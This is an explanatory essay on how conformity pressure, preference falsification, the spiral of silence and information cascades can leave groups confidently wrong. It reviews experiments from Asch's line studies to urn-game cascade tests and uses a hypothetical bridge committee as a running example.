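# How consensus pressure silences dissent and entrenches error in groups

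## Corrective and self-reinforcing feedback in a group's beliefs

People take much of what they believe from others, and they adjust what they say to suit the people around them. Since the mid-twentieth century, social psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied how these two habits can leave a group confidently wrong, and how much ordinary disagreement protects against that.

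A hypothetical nine-member town committee wrongly believes that an old road bridge will last another ten years. Five members each know something that counts against this belief. One has seen rust under the deck, another has heard that lorry traffic has doubled, a third knows that the same engineer was far too hopeful about a similar bridge, a fourth has noticed that the survey skipped the foundations, and a fifth remembers a cheap repair. No single item settles the matter, but together they would persuade almost anybody. The chair opens by remarking that everyone seems happy with the bridge. The four who are happy nod, and each of the other five decides that her own item is too small to justify a delay. The minutes record agreement, and at the next meeting somebody cites them as a reason not to discuss the bridge again.

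If the five had spoken, the committee would have had corrective feedback, a process in which a group's error produces a response, such as voiced disagreement, that reduces the error. Engineers call this negative feedback, and a thermostat is the usual example. "Negative" here means error-reducing, not unpleasant, so a friendly remark that corrects someone's mistaken belief is negative feedback. The committee instead had self-reinforcing, or positive, feedback, in which a belief's popularity produces further support for it, whether or not it is true.

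Cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, at first dealt mostly with corrective feedback. In *The Second Cybernetics*, Maruyama (1963) argued that self-reinforcing feedback deserved equal attention, and illustrated it with a city on a uniform plain. One farmer settles at an arbitrary spot, others follow, a tool shop opens, and a village grows there. A historian who later looks for the site's geographical advantage will find none. Beliefs can likewise grow from an early accident where one would expect a good reason. Most real systems contain both kinds of loop, and Maruyama pointed out that whether a deviation grows or dies out depends on the strength of each.

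A toy calculation makes the point about strength. It is an illustration and not a published model. Let the committee's error be the gap between how safe it thinks the bridge is and how safe the bridge really is, and let each round of discussion multiply that error by

1 + r − c

where r is reinforcement and c is correction. With r = 0.1 and c = 0.3 the multiplier is 0.8. The error shrinks by 20% a round, and after ten rounds about a tenth of it is left. Now let four in five objectors fall silent, and suppose that correction falls in proportion. Then c is 0.06, the multiplier is 1.04, and the error grows by 4% a round. After ten rounds it is almost half as large again as at the start. Nobody has become more gullible, since r has not moved. The tipping point comes where c equals r, which on these numbers means one objector in three still speaking.

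The calculation leaves out a good deal, including differences in the strength of objections. One photograph of a cracked pier may do more to correct the error than four vague worries. The calculation also treats r and c as separate, but silence may raise r as well as lower c, because listeners may take it for assent. If that raised r to 0.2 in the quiet committee, the error would grow by 14% a round instead of 4%.

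*Sounds of Silence*, by the New York University management scholars Morrison and Milliken, describes this double effect in firms. When employees hold back bad news, errors tend to persist and may grow, while top managers may interpret the quiet as consensus and success. Of the working MBA students Morrison and Milliken interviewed, 85% had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, which summarises a 2003 paper by the same two scholars and a colleague, reports what is almost certainly the same 85%, from only 40 interviews. Such silence is probably common, but because the figure includes people who had felt this way only once, it doesn't show how much correction a firm loses.

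### Informational and normative influence

The five quiet members may have had different reasons for saying nothing. One may have thought that eight contented colleagues were unlikely to be wrong and that the rust must be cosmetic. Another may have been sure she was right but unwilling to annoy the chair. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) introduced the names still used for these motives. Informational influence leads people to follow others because they take others' views as evidence of what is true. Normative influence leads people to follow others to win approval or avoid punishment.

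Their experiment tried to separate the two. They asked 101 students to match the length of a line with one of three others, an easy task, while the other apparent participants gave unanimous wrong answers on 24 of 36 trials. Students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction, while those who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons made 5.92. In another version with partitions, the experimenters told each group of four that it was a team and that the five most accurate of twenty teams would win theatre tickets, and the average rose to 12.47.

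People who do this task alone average fewer than one error, so the average of 5.92 behind partitions suggests considerable informational influence. Some students there probably still feared disapproval, because several had not grasped that their answers were anonymous. The rise to 12.47 in the team version is more surprising, because the prize was for accuracy. Deutsch and Gerard attributed it to normative influence, and seven of the fifteen students in that version mentioned, unprompted, a feeling of obligation to the others, compared with none of the thirteen in the plain anonymous version. But the prize may also have increased informational influence, by giving students reason to think that the others were looking carefully and that their answers were therefore better evidence. The remarks about obligation favour normative influence, but groups of fifteen and thirteen are too small to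 show how much each contributed.

In another variation, when students behind partitions wrote down their own answers before seeing anyone else's, their errors fell from 5.92 to 1.37.

### Private belief and public statement

Informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, meaning that the person really does change her mind, according to BCcampus' *Influencing and Conforming*, a chapter of an open psychology textbook. Normative influence may change only what she says. A member who has talked herself out of worrying about the rust no longer has an objection to make, while one who is just being polite still has hers and might raise it if speaking up became easier.

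Preference falsification is publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. It goes further than keeping quiet, because the falsifier actively supports a position she doubts. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term, and he and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later distinguished it from knowledge falsification, in which the pretence concerns facts. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) uses Love Canal, an abandoned chemical waste dump in New York State, as its running example. An official who pretends to favour moving the residents away falsifies a preference, while one who endorses a report despite knowing of data that make it suspect falsifies knowledge. Falsifying knowledge hinders the correction of errors more directly, because other people will reason from the report.

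People may change what they say because of pressure they only expect. Kuran and Sunstein describe an official who thinks a waste spill is harmless but slants her account of it in case opinion later turns and she looks weak on the environment. They call this reputational insurance. Each such statement adds to the apparent consensus and so to the pressure on the next speaker, which makes the process self-reinforcing even when no one has been persuaded. Some people even punish dissent from a view they privately doubt, which is known as false enforcement.

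Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which many people privately doubt a view but wrongly think that most others hold it. Unlike preference falsification, which is something a person does, it is a mistaken belief about other people, and silence alone can produce it. Five of the nine bridge committee members had doubts, and each could reasonably have thought she was the only one. In 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported that the mistake was widespread among young married men in Saudi Arabia. Of about 1,500 men surveyed, 82% supported women working outside the home, and 92% underestimated how many other men agreed.

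*Conformity Concerns* (Orzach, 2026) models how such a state might last. People act one after another, each with some private evidence about the facts and some personal taste, and each wants the others to think that his tastes are close to the community's average. In the simplest case, everyone already knows both the facts and the average taste. Let κ be the weight that people put on seeming average. At κ = 0 they follow their own tastes in full. As κ rises to a quarter they tone their actions down, eventually to half strength, but an observer who knows how much toning down to expect can still work out each person's taste. Above a quarter everybody does the same thing, so the observer learns nothing from their actions. Unlike in the toy calculation, the information is lost all at once.

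The fuller model adds uncertainty about the facts and about the average taste. People then also suppress evidence, because others would take an unusual reaction to it as a sign of unusual tastes. A committee member who brings up rust, for example, may look like someone who never liked the council. If people care enough about seeming average, their choices permanently stop carrying information, and errors about both the facts and their peers persist. But Orzach finds that learning would remain efficient if people wanted only to act like their neighbours, however strongly, and did not mind what the neighbours inferred about them.

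The model also implies that learning what others privately think can break this kind of silence, but learning more facts about the matter itself will not. In support, Orzach cites a 1998 study in which undergraduates who learned their classmates' real attitudes to alcohol drank roughly 40% less than those who heard only about the health risks. This result fits the model, though a drinking habit is quite different from a belief about a bridge.

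### Condorcet's jury theorem

All this matters more because one well-informed person cannot do a group's thinking for it. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument that many judgements are better than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes his argument for a group that decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties).

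Each vote is like a toss of a coin slightly biased towards the truth. You can learn little from one toss, but the bias shows over many. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, if each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of 17 members is right more than 80% of the time. If each member is right only 55% of the time, it takes 71 members to do as well.

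If sixteen of the seventeen simply copy the first, the vote is unanimous and is right 60% of the time, as often as the first member alone. Kuran and Sunstein give a similar example. Ames says that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr, who had doubts, believes it because Ames does, and Cotton believes it because Ames and Barr do. Douglas joins without further thought, and Entin concludes that four friends cannot all be wrong. All five now hold the belief, but at most one has looked into it. Economists call such copying an information cascade when it is a rational response to what earlier people did.

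Copying is the most visible way to lose independence, but members who never meet can still go wrong together if they read the same misleading report or learned the same faulty method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses that a secret ballot doesn't remove these shared causes, although it stops one vote from influencing another. Enlarging such a group raises its accuracy only to roughly the chance that the shared evidence points the right way. In an illustrative case from the entry's supplement, the members' accuracy varies with the circumstances, from never right to always right, and averages about 60%, as before. The majority of an unlimited crowd is then right only about 75% of the time, less often than the majority of seventeen independent members who are each right 60% of the time.

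### When agreement is good evidence

Deference can still be sensible. Deutsch and Gerard remark that we learn from birth that other people's judgements are often reliable, and they compare taking these judgements into account to consulting a measuring instrument. Copying one person is sometimes more accurate than voting. If the nine committee members are each right 60% of the time and vote independently, the majority will be right about 73% of the time. If one of them is an engineer who is right 90% of the time, the other eight do better to follow her. People who know little about a risk are often in this position, and Kuran and Sunstein say it is not irrational for them to let the apparent views of others guide them.

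So agreement is often good evidence, but its strength depends largely on whether a person with a contrary fact would have mentioned it. Suppose the bridge is as likely to be unsound as sound and that, if it is unsound, each of five members has an even and independent chance of having noticed something. If everyone who noticed something would report it, five silences lower the chance that the bridge is unsound from 50% to about 3%. If each person who noticed something had only a one-in-five chance of reporting it, the same five silences lower it to about 37%. An onlooker hears the same silence in both cases. A secret ballot held alongside the usual show of hands would give some idea of whether members were withholding doubts.

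## Asch's line experiments and the willingness to speak against a majority

Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, invented the line task that Deutsch and Gerard used. In earlier experiments by other psychologists, students had appeared to change their opinions as soon as they heard what a majority or an expert thought. Asch suspected that some of them had changed only their answers, perhaps to oblige the experimenter. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he also questioned the common assumption that a propagandist can persuade people of any idea, whatever its merits. He therefore chose a question with an obvious right answer and put one person who could see it in a group where everyone else gave a wrong answer.

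Asch described the procedure in full in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956). About eight male students sat in a classroom facing two cards, one showing the single line and the other the three numbered choices. They called out their answers in seating order. All but one were confederates whom Asch had coached. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer before his turn.

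The confederates answered correctly on six of the 18 trials, including the first two, which gave the subject some reason to trust them. On the other twelve, the critical trials, they all gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line that was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. Asch told them not to argue, look straight at the subject or act surprised at his answers, so any pressure he felt came mostly from the disagreement itself. For comparison, 37 other students wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's. Of these, 35 made no mistakes on the critical trials, and fewer than 1% of the answers were wrong.

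The 123 students who faced the majority answered wrongly on 36.8% of critical trials, but individuals varied widely. Twenty-nine (24%) never went along with the majority, while the other 94 (76%) did so at least once. Thirty-five went along on eight or more of the twelve critical trials, including six who did so on all twelve. The pressure stayed about the same with repetition. When Asch tripled the number of critical trials for another 19 students, the error rate was 37.6% and remained roughly level after the first trial.

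Popular accounts tend to stress the 76% of participants who conformed at least once and overlook that nearly two thirds of the answers were right. In 1990 the psychologists Ronald Friend, Yvonne Rafferty and Dana Bramel complained that textbooks presented a study of independence and conformity as a study of conformity alone. Asch's own account supports them, since he wrote that the majority's effect was not "even the strongest force at work", because most answers matched the actual lengths of the lines.

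The objection has some force for groups too. Suppose each of the five doubters on the bridge committee had a 36.8% chance of giving in to the others, as Asch's students did. The chance that all five would give in is less than 1%, so the committee would almost certainly hear at least one objection. But the state of a bridge is harder to judge than the length of a line, and the chair never asked the members for their opinions one by one, whereas Asch's students had to answer. One student, who yielded once and was ashamed of it, said he wouldn't have done it if he hadn't been required to answer. If he had been free to keep quiet, Asch would have recorded no error, but the group still wouldn't have heard what he saw.

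### Changed minds and changed answers

Asch interviewed his subjects straight after the experiment, and those who had yielded gave different reasons. A very few seemed unaware that they had yielded. Others had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right, although the lines often still looked the same to them. Others went on believing their eyes but couldn't bear to stand out.

Some of the students who thought they were wrong told Asch that they had gone along with the majority to avoid spoiling his results. They had come to see their own correct observations as errors that would contaminate the data, which is a rather perverse form of informational influence. Many students suspected that the others were following the first speaker, but they yielded anyway.

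Some of the independent students also believed the majority was right. They reported what they saw anyway, because the experimenter had asked them to and they thought honesty required it. Self-confidence helps, but a group can get a correct report even from someone who believes it is mistaken, if she feels obliged to give it.

These interviews are only a rough guide to what the students were thinking. All those who yielded underestimated how often they had done so. One who had yielded on every critical trial estimated a quarter or a third. Asch got firmer evidence by changing the conditions of the experiment.

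In one variation, Asch had 14 students write their answers down. Each arrived "late", and the experimenter told him that he could no longer join the spoken round but could listen and record his own judgements. The error rate fell to 12.5%, about a third of the rate with spoken answers. Taken at face value, this means that roughly two thirds of the original errors were changes in what students said, not in what they believed. Some of the remaining errors may not reflect changed beliefs either, because 13 of the 14 students assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the majority's answers.

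Privacy made less difference in other experiments. Deutsch and Gerard's partitions cut errors by only about a sixth. In *Culture and Conformity*, Bond and Smith (1996) pooled 133 experiments that used the line task and found no significant difference in conformity between experiments where the majority would learn the subject's answer and those where it would not. Only 14 of the experiments kept the answer from the majority, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference. The results may also differ from Asch's because his late arrivals were outside the group's procedure, whereas students behind partitions still took their turn in it. There is evidence that some subjects came to believe the majority and that others only went along with it, but not for a fixed ratio between the two.

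Giving the subject an ally made at least as much difference as letting him write down his answers. When one other person answered correctly throughout, errors fell to about a quarter of their usual rate. The subjects felt warmly towards this person but denied that he had made them independent. A dissenter could help even when he contradicted the subject. Errors fell to 9% when Asch told the lone dissenter to choose a line even further from the truth than the majority's. A dissenter who picked a line between the majority's choice and the right one reduced the majority's effect by only about a third.

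The dissenter who gave a wildly wrong answer provided no evidence for the right line, so his effect suggests that much of the pressure on the subject came from being the only person to disagree. Managers who appoint a devil's advocate hope for a similar effect. But the dissenter's answer may also have shown the subject that people in the room could see the lines differently, which would make the majority's answer look less like a plain fact.

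Asch also tested what happened when students lost their ally. In one version, the ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority. During those six trials, 18 of 27 students were completely independent. Once the ally switched, errors immediately rose to about the level of students who had never had any support. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. So a dissenter who joins the majority may do more to silence others than one who leaves.

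The size of the majority mattered up to a point. A single opponent had almost no effect. Two opponents produced errors on 13.6% of critical trials, and three produced errors on 31.8%. Asch found little further increase with majorities of up to 15. He thought three people were enough to seem representative of what anybody would see, which is an informational account. A normative account fits just as well, because disagreeing with one person is ordinary but disagreeing with several is awkward.

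The famous claim that three are enough is open to doubt. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, points out that Asch's publications give different sizes for some of the majorities. The largest is listed as 16 members in a 1951 paper, but as 10 to 15 in a book that reprinted the paper a year later. In his own analysis of 125 line experiments, Bond found that the effect of size depended on the setting. When people answered publicly in face-to-face groups, his estimates imply that each extra opponent raised conformity by about 0.08 standard deviations. When they answered privately in such groups, conformity fell as the majority grew, but it rose when they answered privately in separate booths. Only 15 of the experiments used private answers, so a few more studies could change this pattern.

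### Later replications and the effect of stakes

Bond and Smith pooled experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants in total. On average, participants went along with the majority on 29% of critical trials, but the figure for individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. Experiments that exactly copied Asch's lines and his use of confederates averaged 25%, so his own 36.8% was relatively high.

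Several commentators had suggested that American students were unusually timid when Asch tested them, during Senator McCarthy's campaign against suspected communists. Bond and Smith did find that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Their estimates imply a fall of about 0.3 standard deviations over forty years, compared with an average effect of 0.92. The decline looked steady, and they found no sign of the dip in the Vietnam years and later recovery that the psychologist Knud Larsen had proposed.

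They also found more conformity in collectivist countries, where people tend to put the goals of their family or group ahead of their own. This held for each of the three international surveys of values they used to classify the countries. But 97 of the 133 experiments took place in the United States, and ten countries contributed only one each. The general tendency is believable, but the evidence is too thin to rank individual countries. Among the American experiments, conformity was lower when the majority belonged to a group the subject did not identify with. Members of a close-knit committee may therefore find it harder to disagree than outsiders would.

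Researchers have since replaced the lines with sounds, cartoons, trivia questions and wine. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The Power of Social Influence*, used lines again. They recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and placed each one with five confederates, who answered wrongly on six of ten trials. A randomly chosen half of the participants earned one Swiss franc for every correct answer. On the six trials, the error rate was 33% without payment and 25% with it. Payment reduced errors by about a quarter, and a larger sum might have reduced them further.

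Paying people for accuracy can reduce or increase conformity, depending on how hard the task is. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) tested this in two experiments, reported in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*. As Franzen and Mader describe the design, 90 participants tried to identify or describe men they had just seen, after two confederates had given wrong answers. Some could win $20 by finishing in the top 12% for accuracy. On the easy version of the task, the prize roughly halved the conformity rate, to 15%. On the hard version, people who could win the prize conformed more than those who could not. The second experiment also found more conformity on a hard task when accuracy mattered more.

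The two kinds of influence are the most likely explanation. On an easy task, the participant already knows the answer, and agreeing with the others only spares her some discomfort. A prize gives her a reason to answer correctly despite that discomfort. On a hard task, she doesn't know the answer, so a prize gives her a reason to look for better evidence, which the others' answers seem to provide. The others were wrong in this case, but she couldn't tell. Deutsch and Gerard's theatre tickets increased conformity even on an easy task, but the whole team shared that prize.

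Franzen and Mader's result led them to doubt earlier reports that incentives increase conformity. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because matching lines is fairly easy, and Baron and colleagues had also found that money reduced conformity on easy tasks. Franzen and Mader also review an online experiment by Syon Bhanot and Charles Williamson, in which 391 people answered trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer to each. Payment made them choose the popular answer more often. That also fits an explanation based on task difficulty, since people who don't know the answer have little else to go on. However, the samples in this literature are mostly small, and the studies differ in much besides difficulty.

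High stakes therefore do little to protect a group from shared error. The safety of a bridge matters far more than the length of a line, but it is also much harder to judge, and a committee member may defer to her colleagues because she wants to get it right.

Franzen and Mader also asked their participants five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, after the confederates had all given the same answer. When asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said yes if the confederates had said yes, compared with 29% if the confederates had said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions. If the group's influence is equally strong in both directions, this is the share of people who would switch sides when the whole group opposed them, so it can be compared with the 33% for lines.

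These were moderate questions on which many students may have had no firm view. The questionnaire that followed measured personality, so we don't know how many participants had changed their minds and how many were merely being agreeable. Either way, anyone listening would have been misled about what Bernese students thought.

### The spiral of silence

Asch's majority followed a script. It said the same thing whether the subject agreed or not, so his answer could not feed back into the pressure on anyone else. In a real public it can. In 1974 the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that this produces a spiral of silence, in which an opinion that seems to be losing ground loses its voice as well. Her process is a loop with four steps:

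1. People fear isolation, so they watch the media and those around them to judge which opinions are gaining support.
2. Those who think that their side is gaining speak freely, while those who think that it is losing keep quiet.
3. The side that speaks therefore seems larger than it is, and the quiet side seems smaller.
4. People notice the apparent shift, more of the losing side fall silent, and the process begins again.

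This self-reinforcing loop can start from a mistaken impression. Noelle-Neumann thought that some people would fall silent and eventually change their minds. She also allowed for a "hard core" who speak up regardless of what others think, and who may keep a losing view from disappearing.

The idea grew out of the 1965 West German election. From December 1964 until September 1965, polls showed the two main parties level, while the public's expectation of who would win moved steadily. In the last days, 3 to 4% of voters shifted towards the expected winner. This late swing is suggestive, but it is weak evidence for silence in particular because voters mark their ballots in private. Those who switched had presumably been persuaded, or liked to be on the winning side.

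Most later research has tested the second step, whether people are less willing to speak when they think others disagree with them. In 1997 Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan combined 17 surveys with more than 9,500 respondents and found an average correlation of only about 0.05. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10. The correlation was no weaker online than offline, and it was largest, at 0.34, when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, meaning those they encounter in their own lives.

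To express such correlations as percentages, suppose that half of all people speak up and half believe most others agree with them. A correlation of 0.10 then means that 55% of those who expect agreement speak up, compared with 45% of those who expect disagreement. At 0.05 the figures are about 52% and 48%, and at 0.34 they are 67% and 33%.

If everyone in an evenly divided public came to believe that one side was winning, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that the voices people hear split 55 to 45 in favour of that side. This would help sustain the mistake but fall some way short of silencing the other half. At 0.34, people would hear twice as many voices from the supposed winners as from their opponents. If so, the spiral of silence is much stronger within families and neighbourhoods than across a nation, contrary to the usual picture of a lone citizen cowed by mass opinion. These figures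 are only illustrations, since a correlation may partly reflect other differences between people who speak and people who don't.

Researchers also dispute what the surveys measure. Noelle-Neumann's best-known question asked people to imagine spending several hours on a train with a stranger who raises a controversial subject, and to say whether they would join in. An imaginary passenger can't show disapproval, so the question may miss the fear that the theory is about. Glynn and her colleagues therefore urged researchers to observe whether people actually speak. If hypothetical questions were the main reason for the weak results, studies using other measures should find larger effects, but Matthes and colleagues found that the correlation did not vary with a study's design or its way of measuring expression. This weakens the complaint but doesn't refute it, because people's reports of their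 own outspokenness may be as unreliable as their predictions, just as Asch's students could not say accurately how often they had given in a few minutes earlier.

Even a perfect measure of willingness to speak would test only part of the loop. On the third step, Zerback and Fawzi (2016), in *Can Online Exemplars Trigger a Spiral of Silence?*, found that a fairly small number of online opinions considerably changed how much public support people thought there was for evicting violent immigrants. Readers apparently treated the few people who chose to post as a fair sample of the public. If they had allowed for those who kept quiet, the comments would have influenced them less, and there would have been little to sustain the spiral.

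## The urn experiments: how rational copying stops a group from learning

Asch's students risked embarrassment if they disagreed, and the people in Noelle-Neumann's theory feared isolation. In the early 1990s economists asked what would happen in a group without such fears. Its members would all reason perfectly and want only the right answer. The economists found that the members could still agree on a wrong answer, and that almost all of them would then ignore evidence that could have corrected it.

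Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch set out the simplest model of this kind in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published another model the same year. In his version, the right answer is a single point on a line, and each person has either no clue to it or one clue that may be worthless. Banerjee called the result herding, but economists also use that word for several other things, so "information cascade" is clearer.

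Experimenters usually present the simpler model as a game with two urns. In the red urn, seven in ten balls are red, and in the blue urn, seven in ten are blue. A coin toss decides which urn is used. Each player in turn draws a ball, looks at it in secret, puts it back and announces which urn she thinks it came from. She hears all the earlier guesses but never sees the other players' balls, and she earns money only if her own guess is right. Her ball is her private signal, and its color matches the urn's with probability p, here 0.7.

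### The first three guesses

Ruth goes first and her ball is her only evidence, so she names its colour. Everyone can work out what she drew. Suppose she says red.

Jonas goes second. If his ball is red, he says red. If it is blue, the two balls cancel out, so the urns are equally likely and he tosses a coin.

Tess goes third. If Jonas has also said red, she knows that Ruth drew red and that Jonas probably did too, although he may have drawn blue and tossed a coin. If Tess draws blue, her ball cancels Ruth's and leaves only Jonas's guess. His guess is weaker evidence than a ball, but it still makes the red urn more likely, at about 57%, so she says red. She would also have said red if she had drawn a red ball, so the others learn nothing about her ball from her guess.

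The fourth player understands this, so he disregards Tess's guess. That puts him in the same position she was in, and he says red whatever he draws. Everyone after him does the same, so a thousand people may end up saying red based on one ball and one guess.

If Ruth and Jonas disagree, their guesses cancel out and Tess is in the same position as the first player. A cascade begins as soon as one colour is two guesses ahead. This usually happens early. When p is 0.7, the chance that ten players finish without a cascade is about 1 in 2,500.

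Nobody in this story has made a mistake. Tess maximises her own chance of being right, and she has no reason to consider how knowing the colour of her ball would have helped the people behind her. Economists call this kind of effect on others an externality, like the smoke a factory blows over its neighbours.

### How often the group is wrong

The first two guesses have three possible outcomes. Both are right if both players draw the right colour, or if only Ruth does and the coin sends Jonas her way. The chance of this is p² + p(1 − p)/2, which simplifies to p(p + 1)/2. With p at 0.7 it comes to 59.5%. By the same reasoning both guesses are wrong 19.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases they differ, and the next two players face the same odds again. Because those fresh starts repeat until a cascade forms, the long-run chance that the group settles on the right answer is

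p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

With p at 0.7, this is 1.19 divided by 1.58, or about 75%, so about a quarter of such groups settle on the wrong urn. The thousandth player is right only about five percentage points more often than if she had relied on her own draw alone.

The group's evidence is far better than that. If the players showed one another their balls, the majority color would point to the right urn 90% of the time with nine balls and 98% of the time with 25. With a few hundred balls, a mistake would be practically impossible. The order of the draws also matters more than it should. Two reds followed by two blues can produce a red cascade, while the same balls in reverse order can produce a blue one.

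The 75% figure depends partly on undecided players tossing a coin. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the three decades of work that followed, undecided players go by their own ball instead. Jonas's guess then always reveals what he drew, and the group is right about 84% of the time. That is still low for a group that has drawn a thousand balls, and accuracy falls as the evidence gets weaker. If each ball is right 55% of the time, the group is right about 57% of the time with coin tosses and 60% without them.

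Two other assumptions matter more. One is that players can choose only between red and blue. If each player instead stated a probability, and earned more the closer it was to the truth, a ball that contradicted the majority would shift her figure slightly, and the others would see that evidence in her answer. Similarly, the members of the bridge committee would learn more from one another by each saying how many years the bridge had left than by voting on whether it was safe. A wide choice of answers doesn't always help, though. Banerjee's players can name any point on the line, but they herd anyway, because a near miss earns nothing and so they have no reason to adjust their answers slightly. According to the survey, an attractive middle option can also start a cascade sooner.

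The model also assumes that no one ever has very strong evidence. If a player occasionally drew a ball that was almost conclusive, she would go against the others, everyone would notice, and the group would eventually get the answer right. How long that would take depends on how rare such draws are.

### A slightly better-informed first speaker

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch show that a group can be worse off when the person who knows most speaks first.

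Suppose Ruth's signal is right 71% of the time, everyone else's is still right 70% of the time, and they all know this. When Jonas's ball differs from hers, her evidence now slightly outweighs his instead of tying with it, so he repeats her guess whatever he drew, and so does everyone after him. The cascade begins with the first guess, and the group is right 71% of the time.

If Ruth's signal is right only 69% of the time, Jonas trusts his own ball over hers, so his guess reveals what he drew and Tess can use both signals. With these numbers, the group in the model ends up right about 80% of the time, about nine points more than when Ruth's signal was right 71% of the time. Only Ruth and Jonas do worse. Ruth's accuracy falls from 71% to 69%, and Jonas's falls from 71% to 70%.

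This is a problem only when the first speaker's advantage is small. The bridge committee's engineer, who was right 90% of the time, would still be worth following. The danger comes from a member with slightly more experience than her colleagues, whose opinion is enough to stop them from using their own evidence but not good enough to replace it. The group would do better if such members spoke last, but Bikhchandani and colleagues think they will often speak first, since they have the least to gain from waiting to hear everyone else.

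### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first laboratory test in 1997. Six people at a time played the urn game with balls that indicated the correct urn two thirds of the time. Players who drew a ball that contradicted a cascade usually ignored it, as the theory predicts, but more than a quarter of the time they guessed the urn their ball indicated.

Later researchers wondered whether six guesses were enough to tell. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran the game with 20 or 40 players at the California Institute of Technology and the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2002 and 2003. Players saw each guess on a computer as it came in, and earned a dollar for a right guess and ten cents for a wrong one. Some played with balls that indicated the correct urn five times in nine, barely better than chance, and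 others with balls that did so six times in nine.

According to the model, nearly every sequence should have ended in a single cascade that nobody broke. That happened in 17 of 206 sequences with 20 players and 8 of 116 with 40. In the rest, cascades formed, collapsed and formed again.

| Ball right | Players | Sequences | Ended in one unbroken cascade | Average number of cascades | Wrong cascades that were followed by a correct one after breaking |
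|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 22.7% |
| 5 in 9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 11.0% |
| 6 in 9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 30.5% |
| 6 in 9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 20.0% |

In 84% of cases, the player who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it. The next players seem to have understood this. About three quarters of the guesses made right after a break matched the guesser's own ball, so one dissenter was enough to get players to use their own evidence again, at least briefly.

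Goeree and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people make mistakes, make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and know that everyone else does the same. If a player who has seen her ball believes that the urn is red with probability π, she says red with probability

1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 − 2π)))

where λ measures how closely her guesses follow her beliefs. At λ = 0 she guesses at random. As λ grows, she comes closer to the perfect reasoner of the original model. Anywhere in between, a player with a contrary ball is more likely to break a cascade than a player with a confirming one. Every guess therefore carries a little information, including a guess that goes along with the others, and in a long enough sequence beliefs converge on the truth.

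Anderson and Holt's results indicate the rough size of this effect. Their players broke with a cascade somewhat more than 25% of the time after drawing a contrary ball and nearly 5% of the time after drawing a confirming one. At rates of 25% and 5%, each new player has about an 18% chance of breaking a wrong cascade and a 12% chance of breaking a correct one. A correct cascade is therefore about twice as likely as a wrong one to survive ten more players. In the original model, however, a cascade's length is no evidence of whether it is right.

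The paper's title slightly overstates its findings, however. When a wrong cascade broke, players returned to the same wrong answer nearly four times in five. Correct cascades turned into wrong ones after less than 6% of breaks, so groups did move toward the right answer overall, but slowly. Cascades also lasted much longer when the evidence was better. In a single extra session with 20 players and balls that indicated the correct urn three times in four, 28 of 30 sequences ended in an unbroken cascade. Groups with good evidence should fall into fewer wrong cascades, but they may find it harder to get out of one.

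### Too stubborn and too compliant

The broken cascades suggest that people give more weight to their own evidence than a perfect reasoner would. In 2010 Georg Weizsäcker tested this by pooling the data from 13 cascade experiments. He worked out which guess would have paid best from the actual results of people in the same position, rather than by assuming that the other players were rational. He found that players followed their own signals too often to maximize their winnings. In 2013 Anthony Ziegelmeyer and two colleagues re-analyzed a larger dataset and found the same bias, but a smaller one.

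This stubbornness helps the group. A player who goes with her own blue ball when she would do better to copy loses a little money on average, but everyone after her learns something about what she drew. Because people are not quite as rational as in the model, the group recovers some of the corrective feedback that copying removes.

People are not equally stubborn about all their evidence. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018), seven players guessed in public, with signals that were right two thirds of the time. Others watched and then guessed in private, with signals that were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time. However many public guesses agreed, they never contained more information than about two of the public players' signals. Two of those signals give odds of four to one, while a signal that is right 86% of the time gives odds of six to one, so watchers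 with the best signals should have followed their own signals every time.

The average watcher gave in when the guesses against them outnumbered those on their side by four or more. These watchers lost so much by giving in that they would have done better without seeing anyone else's guesses. Watchers with the weakest signals made the opposite mistake, sticking with them too often.

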